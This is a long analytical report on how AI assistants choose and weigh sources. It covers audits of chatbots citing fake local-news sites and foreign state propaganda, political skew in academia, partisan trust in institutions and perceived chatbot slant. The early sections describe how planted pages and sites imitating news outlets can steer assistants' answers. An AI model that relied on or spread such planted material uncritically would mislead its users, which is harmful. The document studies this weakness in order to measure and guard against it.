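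NewsGuard's figure is compatible with Gardner's audit, in which partisan outlets received only 8.3% of citations even on the questions about attacks, because Gardner counted citations while NewsGuard counted answers with at least one partisan citation. Gardner's answers averaged about ten citations each. If 8.3% of citations were partisan and they were spread at random, the chance that an answer with ten citations contained at least one would be 1 − 0.917¹⁰, or about 58%, so a small share of citations can reach a large share of voters. In practice, partisan citations probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower that chance, and the two audits may define partisan outlets differently.

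A month later NPR, the American public radio network, found ten sites that each support one Democrat in a competitive House race, as Huo (2026) describes in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. One of them had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. A digital security firm linked the ten to a group of 37 sites that mostly support Democrats. NPR could not identify the operators, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in 19 responses, about half of NPR's test. In one case it relied on a site to say that the Democrat had the most detailed published plan on affordability.

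The result shows that a citation count could record these pages as local journalism, and that a user who checked only the source's name under the answer would make the same mistake. The failure wasn't inevitable, since Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. The test doesn't show that ChatGPT prefers Democrats, because it didn't include equally well-made Republican sites about the same races.

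A reader could have recognised the problem without knowing who paid for the sites, because a newspaper that has only ever covered one candidate isn't functioning as a newspaper. An assistant could detect this by looking at a site's other articles, but not by reading only an extract of one page.

Mochizuki and Noguchi measured how exposed assistants are to this kind of manipulation in general. They sorted the publishers behind each citation into three levels by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish a page there, which is difficult on official sites and easy on open platforms. Of the three assistants, some relied mostly on primary sources, while others cited easily planted pages more often. Answers about governing parties relied more on easily planted pages than answers about opposition parties did, so incumbents may be more exposed to manipulation than challengers.

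The user's stated politics and level of political knowledge made little difference. The study measured opportunities for manipulation, not whether manipulation succeeded. A page that is easy to plant can still be accurate, and a government website can mislead readers without outside interference.

### Foreign state media and false stories

Citing a bad source is less harmful if the assistant identifies it as one. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested whether assistants repeat false stories that Russia, China and Iran have spread. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how the researchers turned each of 15 such stories into two questions, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots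 and four search engines, and NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact checks.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all of them rejected the claim about the monastery. They also left a false story unchallenged less often than the search engines did. If anything, the scoring favored the search engines, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made conventional search look worse than it is for most Americans.

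The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. They debunked most of the stories but left them unchallenged more often than the search links did. Google's summaries usually succeeded, while Bing's usually did not. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the answers counted as failures had provided useful context and links.

The chatbots did better than the search engines, even though they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them. The difference was in how the chatbots used the material. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Counting citations would not distinguish that answer from one that repeated the numbers as fact.

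A March 2026 study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The company Forum AI counts a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw, according to its *Introducing NewsBench*. By its standards, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports, so more than half of all the answers failed only because of bias or sources. But an answer sometimes needs to cite state media, as when a user asks what Moscow says about a ceasefire. The useful test is whether the answer identifies the speaker and checks the claim.

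State-aligned sources may still do harm. They appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in answers where it succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, or there may have been little reliable reporting for it to find. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, gives some support to the second explanation. According to NPR, the paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

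At least one chatbot found impersonation harder to handle. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and at the end. A perfect ranking of outlets would have made this error worse, because the model would have given the forgery the real magazine's credibility.

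NPR asked its questions in English. When NewsGuard asked about the Taiwanese petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the false claim that over a third of the population had signed it. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site that French authorities had linked to a network of 13 fake news sites.

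## Surveys and studies of political skew in academia

Language models often defer to experts, so they may pass on any political skew in what experts publish. American professors lean left, as nearly every study of their politics has found, but researchers disagree about how far they lean, why, and whether it affects published findings. The effect on findings matters most for an assistant, because a field made up mostly of Democrats can still get its facts right.

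### Surveys of professors

The best-known modern survey of American professors gives very different totals depending on how the answers are grouped. The sociologists Neil Gross and Solon Simmons surveyed 1,417 full-time professors and found slightly more moderates than liberals, as Cohen (2007) reported in *Moderate Professors Dominate Campuses*. The Washington Times (2008) gives the split as 46% moderate, 44% liberal and 9% conservative. But the professors had chosen from seven options, which Inside Higher Ed lists, and the 46% includes the 18.1% of professors who called themselves slightly liberal and the 10.5% who called themselves slightly conservative. Counting these two groups by their lean gives 62% left, 18% centre and 20% right. Gross and Simmons counted them as moderates because their views differed noticeably from those of their more committed colleagues.

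*How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviews 24 later American studies for Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of views in universities. Shaw and Siddiqi consider two sets of surveys the most rigorous. One, from the Higher Education Research Institute (HERI), is meant to represent all full-time undergraduate teachers at four-year colleges. The other is from the free-speech group FIRE. For the newest survey, *Faculty Attitudes Toward Diversity in their Disciplines* (2026), Siddiqi, Shaw and Selterman invited 49,476 people at 80 randomly chosen institutions. The table compares these with a 1969 survey by Everett Carll Ladd and Seymour Martin Lipset, as reported in Harvard Magazine's *The Rise of Faculty Centrism* (2008).

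| Survey | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladd and Lipset, 1969 | 46% | 27% | 28% |
| Gross and Simmons, 2007 | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| HERI, 2016–17 | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| FIRE, 2024 | 59% | 18% | 17% |
| Siddiqi and colleagues, 2026 | 66% | 18% | 17% |

The surveys covered different groups of professors and offered different answer choices, so the table can't show a precise trend. HERI's respondents, for example, couldn't choose "slightly liberal". In every survey, though, the share of professors on the left is far above the 25% of Americans who now call themselves liberal.

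Response rates to these surveys are low, at 5.6% for FIRE and 7.3% for Siddiqi and colleagues. Gross and Simmons followed up with people who hadn't responded and found them slightly more conservative than those who had. If right-leaning professors were only half as likely as others to answer the 2026 survey, their true share would be about 29% instead of 17%, and the left would still be well ahead with about 56% instead of 66%.

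Shaw and Siddiqi found one survey in which conservatives outnumbered liberals 25.1% to 15.7%. Florida's legislature had required the survey, and the faculty union told its members to ignore it.

### Voter registration and donations

Voter records avoid the problem of non-response but say nothing about many professors. Mitchell Langbert and Sean Stevens looked up 12,372 professors at leading colleges in 30 states and the District of Columbia. According to the National Association of Scholars' *Partisan Registration and Contributions of Faculty in Flagship Colleges*, 48.4% were registered Democrats and 5.7% registered Republicans, a ratio of 8.5 to 1. Among the general public, the ratio was 1.1 to 1. It varied widely by field:

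| Field | Democrats per Republican |
|---|---|
| Economics | 3.0 |
| Chemistry | 4.6 |
| Mathematics | 5.5 |
| Biology | 9.4 |
| Philosophy | 11.4 |
| Psychology | 11.5 |
| English | 26.8 |
| Sociology | 27.0 |
| Anthropology | 42.2 |

For someone asking an assistant whether a minimum wage reduces employment, the relevant ratio is therefore the one in economics, which is much lower than the overall ratio. The overall figure can also understate the skew in other fields. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, pointed out that Gross and Simmons's overall balance looked less lopsided because it included fields such as engineering and the health sciences, where politics rarely bears on the research.

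These ratios leave out the 45.9% of professors who weren't registered with either major party, many of whom weren't registered at all. They also become unstable when there are few Republicans. The study lists Harvard at 88 to 1, based on 88 Democrats and one Republican among 159 professors, so one more Republican would have halved the ratio.

*Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) covers a broader group, including lecturers and professional school faculty, at the main public universities of 33 states. On average, 41% were Democrats, 12% Republicans, 18% non-partisan and 29% not registered. That is about 3.4 Democrats per Republican, well under half of Langbert and Stevens's ratio. The share of Democrats ranged from 35% in engineering to 63% in history, but the share of Republicans did not exceed 15% in any field.

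Political donations show a much larger imbalance. In Langbert and Stevens's sample, 2,081 professors gave only to Democrats and 22 only to Republicans. In a study that FIRE commissioned, Primo found that the typical faculty donor at 55 leading universities was about as far left as Bernie Sanders. But donors are more committed than most voters, and only about 17% of the professors Langbert and Stevens sampled gave anything.

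Party membership can also change when opinions don't. *Politics of the professoriate*, by Chin, Ortega and colleagues, followed all faculty in one state's public university system. Between 2014 and 2024, the Democratic share of registered faculty fell by 7 points to 45%, the Republican share fell by 4 points, and the unaffiliated share rose by 11. Most of that change would not show up in the ratio of Democrats to Republicans.

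### Other countries and newsrooms

European academics lean left too, but less distinctively. Van de Werfhorst (2019), in *Are universities left‐wing bastions?*, used surveys from 31 countries to compare university teachers with other professionals, such as doctors, engineers and lawyers. The teachers were further left on average, but disagreed among themselves about as much as people in other professions did. Their views on immigration, however, were more liberal and more uniform. The sample included only about 1,300 university teachers, or roughly 42 per country, which is too few to describe individual countries well.

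In a 2019 survey of almost 2,500 political scientists in more than 100 countries, 58% placed themselves on the moderate left, 14% on the far left and 27% on the moderate right, Times Higher Education reported. A 2023 repeat of the survey found especially strong support for liberal social views in Western countries, according to Social Science Space's *Survey Examines Global Status Of Political Science Profession*. An assistant that applied American ratios to research from every country would misjudge the skew in many of them.

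American newsrooms have a similar imbalance. In the 2022 edition of the American Journalist survey, a long-running academic study, about 36% of journalists were Democrats, 3% Republicans and 52% independents. Because so many are independents, the ratio of Democrats to Republicans is even less informative for journalists than for professors.

### Self-selection and discrimination

The leftward skew in academia may arise because liberals are more likely to want academic careers, or because universities turn conservatives away. Researchers have tested both explanations, but mostly at different career stages.

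Ethan Fosse, Neil Gross and Joseph Ma looked for discrimination by posing as prospective students and emailing the directors of doctoral programmes. Some emails mentioned the sender's politics. UBC News' *Professors and politics* (2017) reports that the replies contained no significant evidence of bias. According to The Harvard Crimson, Gross concluded that the application process does not directly discriminate against conservatives. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because answering an email takes a director little effort, whereas admitting one student usually means rejecting another. Paul Peterson, a professor of government at Harvard, objected that replies to an email can't support strong conclusions, and the National Association of Scholars' *A Flawed Experiment* calls the study an ingenious idea that "foundered on the details". *The Intersection of Racial and Partisan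 Discrimination*, an email experiment with four-year colleges, also found no direct evidence of political bias, but neither experiment tested hiring, promotion or peer review.

Surveys suggest more bias at those later stages. In 2012, Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers surveyed social and personality psychologists, only 6% of whom called themselves conservative, and found some willingness to disadvantage conservatives in hiring and peer review, as Siddiqi and colleagues recount. In later surveys by the political scientist Eric Kaufmann, just over 20% of academics and about 30% of doctoral students said they would be reluctant to approve a right-wing grant application, Eesti.ca reports. People may act more fairly than they say they would, or may hide their bias.

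Equal prejudice on both sides would still harm conservatives more, because more professors are on the left. With 66% of professors on the left and 17% on the right, if 10% of each side would mark down an opponent, 6.6% of all professors would mark down a conservative and 1.7% would mark down a liberal. In one of FIRE's surveys, faculty on the left were no more willing than others to support the harsher forms of discrimination, although FIRE cautions against concluding that the right discriminates more.

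Van de Werfhorst's data can also be used to test whether universities drive out dissenters. If they did, professors' views should be more uniform than those of other professionals, but they were more uniform only on immigration. Professors with social science degrees were not clearly to the left of social science graduates in other professions. This suggests that much of the lean in European social science arises before anyone applies for an academic job. Student records from an American university, studied by Baum and colleagues, show signs of the same process. Students who arrived as liberals took more courses from Democratic instructors, and this sorting was stronger in advanced courses than in introductory ones.

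Self-selection therefore probably explains much of the skew. Discrimination may add to it, but nobody has measured well by how much. The cause matters for deciding whether universities are fair, but it matters less to someone relying on their research, because conservative reviewers are just as scarce whether conservatives chose not to join a field or were turned away.

### Whether reviewers favour congenial findings

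In 2015, José Duarte, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues argued that the shortage of conservatives in social psychology makes the field less accurate. According to Primo's summary, they hold that researchers' shared politics affects which questions get asked and makes confirmation bias more likely when researchers assess the answers. One of their examples is a study that described disagreement with environmentalist beliefs as a "denial" of reality, even though its measures relied on vague or disputed claims. That design guarantees the finding that people who reject environmentalism deny reality, because it counts the rejection itself as denial.

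Some of the replies published with the paper objected that a liberal majority does not by itself show that findings are biased. Researchers who vote the same way can still be rivals with good reason to expose one another's mistakes. In the survey by Siddiqi and colleagues, 23% of social scientists said they didn't regularly engage with anyone who disagreed with them on substantive questions in their discipline, compared with 36% of scientists and engineers, whose fields generally lean less to the left. But social scientists who argue about methods may still share a political assumption that none of them questions.

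Experiments on peer review give Duarte and colleagues some support. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe a classic experiment in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The activists had higher well-being than other students in one version and lower well-being in the other. Left-leaning reviewers rated the first version more highly. In a Norwegian experiment, researchers rated the same study design more highly when the fictitious study's conclusion supported left-liberal views.

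These experiments show that politics can affect judgments of quality, but not how many false findings enter the literature as a result, since an author can send a rejected paper to another journal.

### One dataset, 71 teams

Borjas and Breznau's own study concerns an earlier stage, when researchers analyse their data. They reused an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

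The average estimates were close, at +0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for other differences between the teams, mainly their academic disciplines, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085 and became statistically significant. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of that gap, including whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by net migration per year, both of which are defensible. Other participants, who judged the designs without seeing the results, gave the moderate teams' designs the highest scores.

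The original team had analysed the same data and concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain the results. Borjas and Breznau argue that this analysis held the design choices constant, which would hide any influence those characteristics had through the choices. In the same way, comparing only football teams that use identical tactics would hide much of a coach's influence.

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) trace the new result to a coding error. The adjustment for disciplines effectively put each of four teams in its own category. A team alone in its category has no influence on the estimated effect of politics, because the adjustment absorbs its whole result. The analysis therefore lost 80 estimates, all from teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Once Auspurg and Brüderl restored them,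 the effect was no longer significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they also ran 84 versions of the analysis and found an effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

Breznau and Borjas (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that their critics have presented no new evidence that warrants a correction. They also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl are themselves biased, because the two have re-examined more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That may be a reason to check the critics' work carefully, but it doesn't show that the four teams should have been excluded from the analysis.

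Borjas and Breznau had already run 883 versions and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser threshold for significance. Two groups of researchers analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions by varying different choices, which is the problem the study was designed to measure.

The experiment is weak evidence for either side. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, too few to reliably detect a modest effect. The direction of the bias is also uncertain, because a positive estimate isn't clearly the pro-immigration answer. A reader of *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* commented that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to reduce support for welfare.

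Even at face value, the result implies only a small error in the field's average. The 31 pro-immigration teams' adjusted estimates were 0.027 higher than those of the 31 moderate teams, and the nine anti-immigration teams' were 0.057 lower. Replacing 11 pro-immigration teams with anti-immigration ones would give 20 of each and lower the average across all 71 teams by about 0.013, less than a sixth of the gap between the two sides.

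### Slant in the published literature

In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) trained a model to predict economists' partisanship from the wording of their papers, using economists whose campaign donations or petition signatures revealed their politics. The model also worked on economists it had not been trained on. Economists' estimates of quantities that matter for policy, such as how high earners respond to taxes, tended to support their own side's policies. Their politics may affect their results, but the influence could also run the other way. For example, an economist might come to support minimum wages after repeatedly finding that they eliminate few jobs.

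The largest study of slant is Manzi's *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024* (2026), which used language models to place about 600,000 abstracts on the American political spectrum of 2025. About 90% of the politically relevant abstracts leaned left, and the average for every discipline was left of centre in every year. The College Fix's *Sociologist looked at 180,000 academic papers over 60 years, 90% lean left* reports that about 180,300 abstracts were politically relevant, so roughly 70% of the collection was not.

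PsyPost's *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt* lists several limits of the method. Abstracts can sound more ideological than the papers they summarise, and a position that counts as left-wing in America may be moderate in Britain. The models also have biases. If their standard for neutral language comes partly from academic writing, they may have missed some of its slant.

An abstract can lean left and still be correct. An accurate paper on the harm caused by lead pipes, for example, might count as left-wing because it supports regulation. To connect slant with error, researchers need an independent check on whether the findings hold up. Diego Reinero and colleagues used replication as that check in a 2020 study of 194 psychology papers whose experiments other researchers had tried to repeat. People from across the political spectrum rated the slant of each abstract.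 Liberal findings were no less likely to replicate than conservative ones. The researchers found modest evidence that strongly slanted findings of either kind replicated less often, but the statistical strength of the original result predicted replication better.

That is the best evidence against a large political discount, at least for psychology experiments. It is less relevant to research that nobody can repeat in a laboratory, such as a study of one state's wage law, and it doesn't cover findings that were never published. Siddiqi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Clark and colleagues as evidence that a considerable share of scholars fear social sanctions for sharing their beliefs on controversial empirical questions. More than half of conservative researchers in North America and Britain admit to censoring themselves, according to Eesti.ca's account of Kaufmann's surveys.

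Primo gives a possible example from finance. Papers that questioned the returns from environmental and social investment policies were almost absent from the top journals until a political backlash began in 2021, and then they started to appear. Primo acknowledges that the cause is difficult to prove. Poor returns in later years could also have given researchers something new to report.

Journals also filter findings for reasons unrelated to party politics. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles published between 2010 and 2024. Among those that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null results in their abstracts, while over 90% highlighted significant ones. If ten teams test an effect that doesn't exist and only the one that gets a positive result by chance publishes, the literature will be wrong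 whatever the teams' politics. A more politically balanced faculty would not fix such errors.

### How much to discount a skewed field

Probability theory shows how a skew affects the value of a report. Suppose economists report that a wage law eliminated no restaurant jobs, a claim that seemed equally likely to be true or false beforehand. Suppose also that the field reports such a claim 90% of the time if it is true and, because of chance or poor data, 20% of the time if it is false. The report then raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

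If political skew increases the false-report rate from 20% to 50%, the report raises the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. It still supports the claim, but much less strongly. It would provide no evidence only if the field were equally likely to report the claim whether it was true or false.

Voter records can't provide the false-report rate, so a field's political makeup alone can't show how much to discount its reports. Suppose 90% of a field leans left, and each report comes from one member chosen at random. If 5% of the left-leaning members would report the claim whatever their data showed, the false-report rate would rise from 20% to only 23.6%, and a report would still raise the probability that the claim is true to 79%. The false-report rate would reach 50% only if about 42% of the left-leaning members did the same.

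The discount also shouldn't apply equally to every finding. In this example, some members always report that the law caused no job losses. A report of job losses can come only from the other members, so it keeps its full weight, at odds of 8 to 1 against the claim. An assistant that distrusted everything from a left-leaning field would wrongly discount findings that go against the field's politics.

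Several papers with the same skew are also weaker evidence than they seem. Five independent reports, each with a false-report rate of 50%, would raise the probability to 95%. If one shared taboo explained all five, the probability could be little higher than the 64% that a single report supports. Copied blog posts raise the same problem, but here the researchers need not have read one another's work. Borjas and Breznau similarly warn in City Journal that a scientific consensus can itself be biased. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers in their experiment wanted stricter immigration laws.

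The size of the discount should depend on the question. A chemist's party registration has no bearing on whether they measured a boiling point correctly. In the restaurant example, politics can influence an estimate of what would have happened without the law more than it can influence a count of jobs from payroll records, because the estimate requires many more choices.

Professors' politics vary by question too. *Ideology in the Classroom* (Wright, Hecht and Saxe, 2025) surveyed more than 2,200 faculty at research universities, over two-thirds of whom were liberal. They overwhelmingly agreed that climate change is a crisis requiring immediate action, but a substantial minority held conservative positions on gender identity, immigration and diversity programmes. Near-unanimity can result from strong evidence rather than bias, but it still means that a researcher whose mistake favours the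 shared view has fewer colleagues with a political motive to catch it.

To estimate a field's false-report rate, researchers with opposing politics could agree on methods in advance and then repeat a random sample of its published analyses. They would compare findings that favour the left with equally strong findings that favour the right. If both failed equally often, it would be hard to justify discounting the field's published findings for political skew, however lopsided its membership. If findings that favour the left failed more often, the difference would help to set the size of the discount. The researchers would still need another way to estimate what the field had left unpublished.

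### From academia to a model's answers

None of these studies follows a political skew from academia into a language model's answers. A study that did would have to establish several links:

1. The research on a particular question departs from what the evidence supports, in a consistent political direction. Neither a count of Democrats nor a count of left-leaning abstracts can establish this.
2. The model encounters that research in training or through search, and doesn't encounter enough other work to correct it.
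3. The research changes the model's answer in the direction of the skew, and by more than its quality justifies.
4. The change occurs partly because the research is academic. If the model responds in the same way to the same text from a think tank, deference to academia isn't the explanation.
5. Other influences don't account for the result. News coverage, the people who rate answers during training, and the developer's instructions could all produce a similar lean.

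Some of these links have partial support. In experiments, models defer to credentialed experts, and they tend to recommend highly cited papers. Collins and colleagues' experiment with fringe physics papers bears on the third link, but it also relied on instructions to trust those papers.

Retrieval would be the easiest place to test the whole sequence. Researchers could choose a policy question whose literature a politically mixed team had already re-examined. They would give a model either the published papers or the corrected versions, keep everything else the same, and compare its answers. They would then repeat the test without the journal names and authors' affiliations. If the published papers moved the answers to the left, and moved them less without the academic labels, the experiment would show that the skew reaches the user and how much deference adds to it. To test whether training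 has the same effect, they could train two copies of a small open model, one on each set of papers, and ask both the same question without any documents.

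## Surveys of whom people trust across political divides

An assistant that relies on professors, newspapers and government agencies will seem well sourced only to people who trust them. In the United States, trust in most of these sources divides along party lines, though how much depends heavily on the question asked.

### Trust by party in the United States

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,193 adults how much they trusted information from news organisations and social media. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* gives the results. The polling company Gallup asked about trust in the mass media in the same month, and Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, breaks down its figures by party. The figures on science come from a Pew survey of 5,111 adults in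 October 2025, described by Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*

| What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal or fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests | 90% | 65% |
| Colleges and universities contribute a great deal or quite a bit to American science | 71% | 46% |
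| A lot of or some trust in information from local news | 81% | 69% |
| A lot of or some trust in information from national news | 73% | 50% |
| A great deal or fair amount of trust in the mass media (Gallup) | 50% | 22% |
| A lot of or some trust in information from social media | 40% | 37% |

Half of Republicans trust national news in Pew's survey, but fewer than a quarter trust the mass media in Gallup's. Pew's standard of "some trust" is easier to meet than Gallup's "a fair amount", and people may think of different outlets when asked about "the mass media" rather than national news. Pew also counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party, while Gallup reports independents separately. A claim that Republicans "don't trust the news" should therefore specify which survey question it is based on.

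The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in national news has narrowed from 43 points in June 2021 to 23, mostly because Republican trust rose from 35% to 50%. Republican trust jumped from 40% to 53% between September 2024 and March 2025, when Donald Trump won an election and returned to office. Newsrooms are unlikely to have become much more accurate in those six months, so some of the change probably reflects how people felt about politics.

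Republican confidence in scientists fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021, and has changed little since. Democratic confidence is close to its April 2020 level. But Pew's question is about scientists' motives, and someone can believe that epidemiologists count cases correctly while doubting that their advice on closing schools serves the public. Among Democrats, graduates are much more likely than non-graduates to have a great deal of confidence in scientists (56% compared with 37%), but among Republicans the difference is small (15% compared with 13%).

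The question about universities concerns their contribution to science, which someone can value while distrusting what they teach. Gallup asks about confidence in higher education overall. The share of Americans expressing confidence fell from 57% in 2015 to 38% in 2026, according to The College Fix's *‘Political agendas’ and workforce prep concerns drive decline in higher ed confidence* (2026). Political agendas were among the main concerns.

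Trust in government is less stable, because supporters of each party tend to trust it more when their party holds the presidency. Opinions about the state of the country can shift the same way. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that the share of Democrats who think America is losing ground in science rose from 37% in 2023, under Joe Biden, to 65% in 2025, under Trump. Among Republicans, it fell from 44% to 32%.

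*Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) describes a poll from the summer of 2026 in which most Americans had little or no trust in the government to provide facts for eight of 11 kinds of federal information. The eight included elections, foreign affairs and the environment, according to PBS News' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (2026).

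People can distrust statistics without suspecting anyone of lying. In a December 2025 poll that Radcliffe and Burton cite, 47% of respondents distrusted the government's economic statistics. Of those, 60% said the numbers failed to measure real people's experiences, and only 35% said someone was faking or manipulating them. An assistant wouldn't address the first group's concern by vouching for the labour office's honesty. They might learn more from an explanation of what its count of restaurant jobs leaves out, such as hours and pay.

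In the summer poll, 60% of Americans also said they would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual if it was based on data, 49% if scientists had verified it, and 39% if an academic institution had. The published figures aren't broken down by party, so they don't show whether data would persuade people who distrust scientists.

### Trust in other countries

The American pattern holds in only some countries. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people. Those on the right trusted scientists less than those on the left in several countries in North America and Europe, but trusted them more in some countries in eastern Europe, South-East Asia and Africa. An assistant that assumed every conservative distrusts scientists would be wrong about many of its users.

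*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) compares trust in language models with trust in other sources, using a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults in Britain. Each person rated six sources on two of six topics, so roughly 670 people answered on each topic. Language models were trusted at least somewhat by 63% on elections and 70% on climate change. On most topics, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than language models. They trusted newspapers and television less, and social media least.

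The 63% is probably too high for the country as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and about 68% of their sample used a language model at least weekly. In a survey Ipsos conducted for the BBC, the national figure was 35%. Weekly users had 3.3 times the odds of trusting language models on elections. Reweighting the sample to match the BBC's figure would lower the 63% to about 54%.

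People further to the right were more likely to trust language models on elections, legal matters and personal relationships, but not significantly more likely on climate change, health or public services. Enock and Margetts call these effects small. On elections, each 10-point step to the right on a 100-point scale multiplied the odds of trust by 1.12. Someone at 75 would therefore have 1.12⁵, or about 1.8, times the odds of someone at 25, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If people at the centre trust language models at the average rate of 63%, a ratio of 1.8 implies rates of about 69% at 75 and 56% at 25.

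American trust in chatbots looks much lower, but the question was harder. In the summer poll, 16% of Americans said information from AI chatbots is always or often based on facts, up from 8% in 2024, while 41% said it rarely or never is.

### When both parties rate the same outlets

When a survey asks about "the media", each person decides which outlets that means. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) avoided this by asking about 60 named websites, including mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites, and sites that published blatantly false stories. Two groups of Americans, of 1,010 and 970 people, said how familiar they were with each site and how much they trusted it.

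Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream sites far more than partisan or false ones. The difference was larger for Democrats, mostly because Republicans trusted mainstream sites less. When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, every mainstream site but one scored higher than all the partisan and false sites. These ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

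That seems to conflict with the negative correlation that Wenzel Neves and colleagues found between Republicans' trust in 27 American outlets and expert ratings. The choice of outlets probably explains much of the difference. A high correlation is easy to reach when the list includes fabricated news, because people only have to separate real newspapers from fakes. The 27 outlets were well known enough for YouGov to poll on, and the parties disagree about how to rank such outlets. In Pew's 2025 survey of individual outlets, as the radio station Coast 93.1 reported, 59% of Democrats trusted the public broadcaster PBS and 4% distrusted it, while 23% of Republicans trusted it and 26% distrusted it. Balanced ratings are therefore good evidence that an outlet isn't a fake, but weaker evidence that one established newspaper is better than another.

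When Pennycook and Rand excluded people who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sites from bad ones. Much of its success apparently came from distrusting unfamiliar names. Such distrust helps people reject fabricated news sites, but it would also penalise an accurate newspaper that few people have heard of. Language models penalise such newspapers too when they favour popular sources.

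Later studies asked people to judge articles instead of outlets. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans rated 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups agreed with fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reported less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*, where people gave 12,883 ratings of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple averages of these ratings nor machine learning applied to them matched professional fact-checkers, and both methods worked best when they used only ratings from people who knew a lot about politics. New stories are harder to judge because nobody has debunked them yet, and an assistant answering questions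 about today's news faces the same difficulty.

### How Democrats and Republicans judge an assistant's slant

In *Measuring perceived slant in large language models through user evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to assess the slant of answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, and collected 180,126 assessments. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also perceived one in the models of seven of the eight companies. People saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they judged the least slanted.

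Because the parties agree, the perception is hard to dismiss as Republican hostility to technology companies. Their agreement doesn't show that the answers were wrong, since an accurate answer can help one side. These models are also several generations old.

The researchers then told the models to be neutral. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, people saw them as less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This change is useful for questions of value, such as whether a minimum wage law was worth having, but it could make answers to factual questions worse. If the payroll count shows that restaurant employment rose, an assistant that replies "there are arguments on both sides" will seem more neutral but be less accurate. The experiment measured how people perceived the answers, so it can't show how often they became less accurate.

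### Being trusted and deserving trust

People can trust an assistant more even when it is no more reliable. Li and Aral (2025) showed this in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a study in which 4,927 Americans each read answers to nine search queries in the spring of 2024. Everyone read the same text, taken from Google's AI summaries, but the researchers varied what surrounded it. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

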